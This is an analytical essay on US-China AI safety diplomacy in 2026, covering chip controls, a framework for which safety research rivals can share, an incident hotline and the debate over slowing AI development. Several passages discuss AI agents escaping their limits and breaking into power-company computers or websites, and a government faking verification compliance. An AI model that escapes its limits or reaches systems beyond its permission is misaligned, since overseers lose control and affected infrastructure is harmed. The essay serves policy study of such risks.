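The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, with the stated purpose of protecting an American advantage in AI. Chinese companies could still rent computing power in data centres abroad, but on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting their remote access to such chips. The rule took effect on the day of the meeting, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

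Bessent led the dialogue about shared risks, while Mint reports that his department and the National Security Council had directed and written the chip rule. He told CNBC that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using.

Cui Fan, a professor in Beijing, thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)). Global Times is a state newspaper and his comment suits Beijing, but it fairly summarizes what Bessent said. A Chinese official who sees American policy this way has reason to be suspicious of American safety proposals. A rule that models must pass tests before release could delay Chinese products,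 and sharing the results would show Washington how capable Chinese models are.

American export controls on advanced chips also make inspections harder for Chinese laboratories to accept. American officials are investigating whether people smuggled such chips to China. A laboratory using smuggled chips could not let inspectors into its data centre without revealing that it had evaded the controls, so it might refuse even if it had nothing to hide about the models it was training.

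The chip controls didn't stop the talks. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the November rule, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. But Xi met Trump and set no public conditions about chips, and China's published account of the meeting didn't mention chip controls. In 2024, by contrast, China had suspended nuclear talks over Taiwan. Alicia Garcia Herrero of the bank Natixis offered one economic explanation, telling The Straits Times that China needed to stop a spiral of new controls and saw Trump as its best chance of doing so.

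### Choosing what rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues propose a way to judge which parts of AI safety research suit such talks. They begin with examples of rivals sharing strategic technology for their own reasons. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. Sharing the designs benefited the Americans because an unauthorised Soviet explosion would have endangered them too. The early devices were also simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons.

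American and Chinese scientists already work together on AI safety. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the most common source of foreign co-authors on American papers in the field, although most of those papers have no foreign co-author. Governments have more to lose from cooperation than scientists do. Bucknall and colleagues ask whether joint research would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. They split the first risk in two, because a government might accept general progress in AI but refuse to help its rival catch up.

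They apply the criteria to four areas:

| Area | Advancing dangerous capabilities | Revealing sensitive information | Opportunities for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification, or checking claims about AI systems and data centres | Unlikely if the checks only confirm what both sides already know | Inspectors might learn about chips or a site's defences | A partner could build in a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
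| Shared protocols, such as safety standards | Very unlikely, since they write down common knowledge | Little, if they avoid sensitive subjects | Not directly, though a country could shape standards to suit its own industry |
| Shared infrastructure, such as computers for research | Possible, since people can use it for other work | Perhaps details of national systems | Misuse of the computers, or hidden back doors |
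| Evaluations, or tests of models | Ways of drawing out a model's best performance could help a rival | High for subjects such as hacking | Joint tests could give a partner access to the models |

Bucknall and colleagues favour verification and protocols. Verification has risks, but governments can design the checks to limit them. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let one another's aircraft photograph their territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. Researchers could also develop verification tools in public and pay outsiders to find hidden flaws. Each side is also more likely to trust a tool that it helped to build.

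The framework shows a difficulty in Bessent's plan to exchange best practices for testing. Trading general advice about keeping records or when to test counts as work on protocols and carries little risk, but explaining how to find out whether a model can attack a power grid means sharing evaluations, one of the most sensitive areas. The American government classifies its test of models' hacking abilities, so Bessent's officials could share little in that area.

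Bucknall and colleagues compare the risks of cooperation and leave its specific benefits to later research. This omission matters most for protocols, which are low-risk partly because they contain what everyone already knows. Two governments could spend years agreeing on them without making any model safer. Verification carries more risk, but it could support a limit that each side would otherwise expect the other to break. Neither government has announced anything on verification so far.

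### An incident hotline under the same criteria

The study recommends common standards for reporting AI incidents but does not assess a hotline. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes its limits and gets into a Chinese power company's computers. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, doubts that Washington could now assure Beijing that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. With a hotline, an American official could report which systems the agent had entered, when it got in and how to shut it out.

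That message would do little to advance dangerous capabilities, because stopping an agent doesn't require knowing how to build one. A full explanation of how the agent escaped might be more useful to a rival, but the caller could leave that out.

The risk of revealing sensitive information is greater. To help the Chinese engineers, the Americans might have to name the software flaw that the agent used, which US intelligence services may have wanted to keep secret. Washington could also learn from China's reply whether China had noticed the intrusion. A warning about stolen model weights would be just as awkward, since the country giving it would be admitting that a company's defences had failed.

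Governments could also use a hotline to deceive each other. A government that had attacked on purpose could blame a runaway agent and ask for patience while its hackers finished. It could also send false warnings to make the other side switch off important systems. The recipient would need some way to check these claims, such as technical records that its own engineers could compare with what they saw. A hotline is therefore a suitable subject for cooperation, but it works much better with modest verification.

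Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, told AFP that the real questions were how the text defined an incident and who would sit at each end of the channel. Bucknall and colleagues would also ask how serious an incident must be before a government has to report it. The channel would work only if officials answered it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed in September 2026 to speed up work on military crisis communications.

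### The argument about slowing down

While the diplomats were discussing incidents, American AI companies were debating whether to slow down. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress within the industry, and cooperating globally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to the Indian news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

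Outside evaluators could begin work without China. But if only American companies slowed down, they would lose some of their lead, and a government that measures security by that lead would object. Amodei's second step therefore depends heavily on the third.

Trump refused to slow AI development, saying on 26 September, the day after Xi's state visit ended, that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The remark came around the time of CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xi had urged safeguards at the White House earlier that week but made no public offer to slow down. China would also gain from an American pause if it was behind, so Washington could suspect that his appeals served Chinese interests, much as Beijing suspects American appeals.

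By 20 November, Trump was promising guardrails because, he said, AI "may be too super". KJZZ links the change to a growing number of technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. At the press conference where he promised guardrails, he also said that "Whoever wins SI wins". A day earlier, he had told the APEC summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

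These positions are more compatible than they seem. Trump objects to other countries writing rules for American companies, but he may accept a few rules that he negotiates himself with China, the only rival he considers serious. American allies would have no part in making such a deal, and it would not cover the pace of AI development unless the two presidents chose to include it.

Some Americans want much more than Amodei proposes. Alexandr Wang, who helped write *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on 22 November warning against a "handover" of society to AI. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Any such law would face the same objection about China as Amodei's proposal.

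### Why the talks got this far

One reading is that security language helped start the talks because both governments take security threats seriously. They have discussed nuclear weapons, hacking and AI agents that escape control, all of which security officials can recognise as dangers. An accident with an AI agent could look like an attack, and neither government wants an unintended crisis. On this reading, it helped that presidents could discuss AI as a danger to the state, since they rarely devote summits to technical standards.

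The timing gives this reading some support because the hotline followed a summer in which AI agents broke into real websites. But those incidents could have persuaded both governments to set up a hotline whatever they called the problem. The people involved also fit the reading less well in 2026 than in 2024. In 2024, national-security staff and diplomats met in Geneva but reached no agreement. In 2026, a treasury secretary and a vice-premier responsible for trade negotiated the hotline, so the wish to preserve a trade truce may have contributed as much as fear of AI.

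The other interpretation is that security language limited the talks to subjects on which neither side had to give anything up. Neither government was planning to let AI launch nuclear weapons. The military agreement of November has no published text, definition or inspections, and the "joint guardrails" have no content yet. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, thinks Xi's aim in this year's summits was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

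This reading is closer to the record, but competitiveness, rather than security, seems to have set the limits. Washington kept chips and the speed of development out of the deal, and both affect the American lead. The deal still included a hotline, which deals with the most alarming security risks but doesn't affect the lead. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in that lead gave him more freedom to approve the talks. If so, a lead can make a government more willing to discuss risks with its rival while leaving it unwilling to discuss the lead itself.

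The hotline may also have greater drawbacks than the second reading implies. The first government to use it would have to admit to its main rival that it, or one of its companies, had lost control of a system. Neither government has publicly reported such a loss of control. Disputes unrelated to AI could also disrupt the arrangement, because it grew out of trade consultations and the trade truce is due to expire in January 2027.
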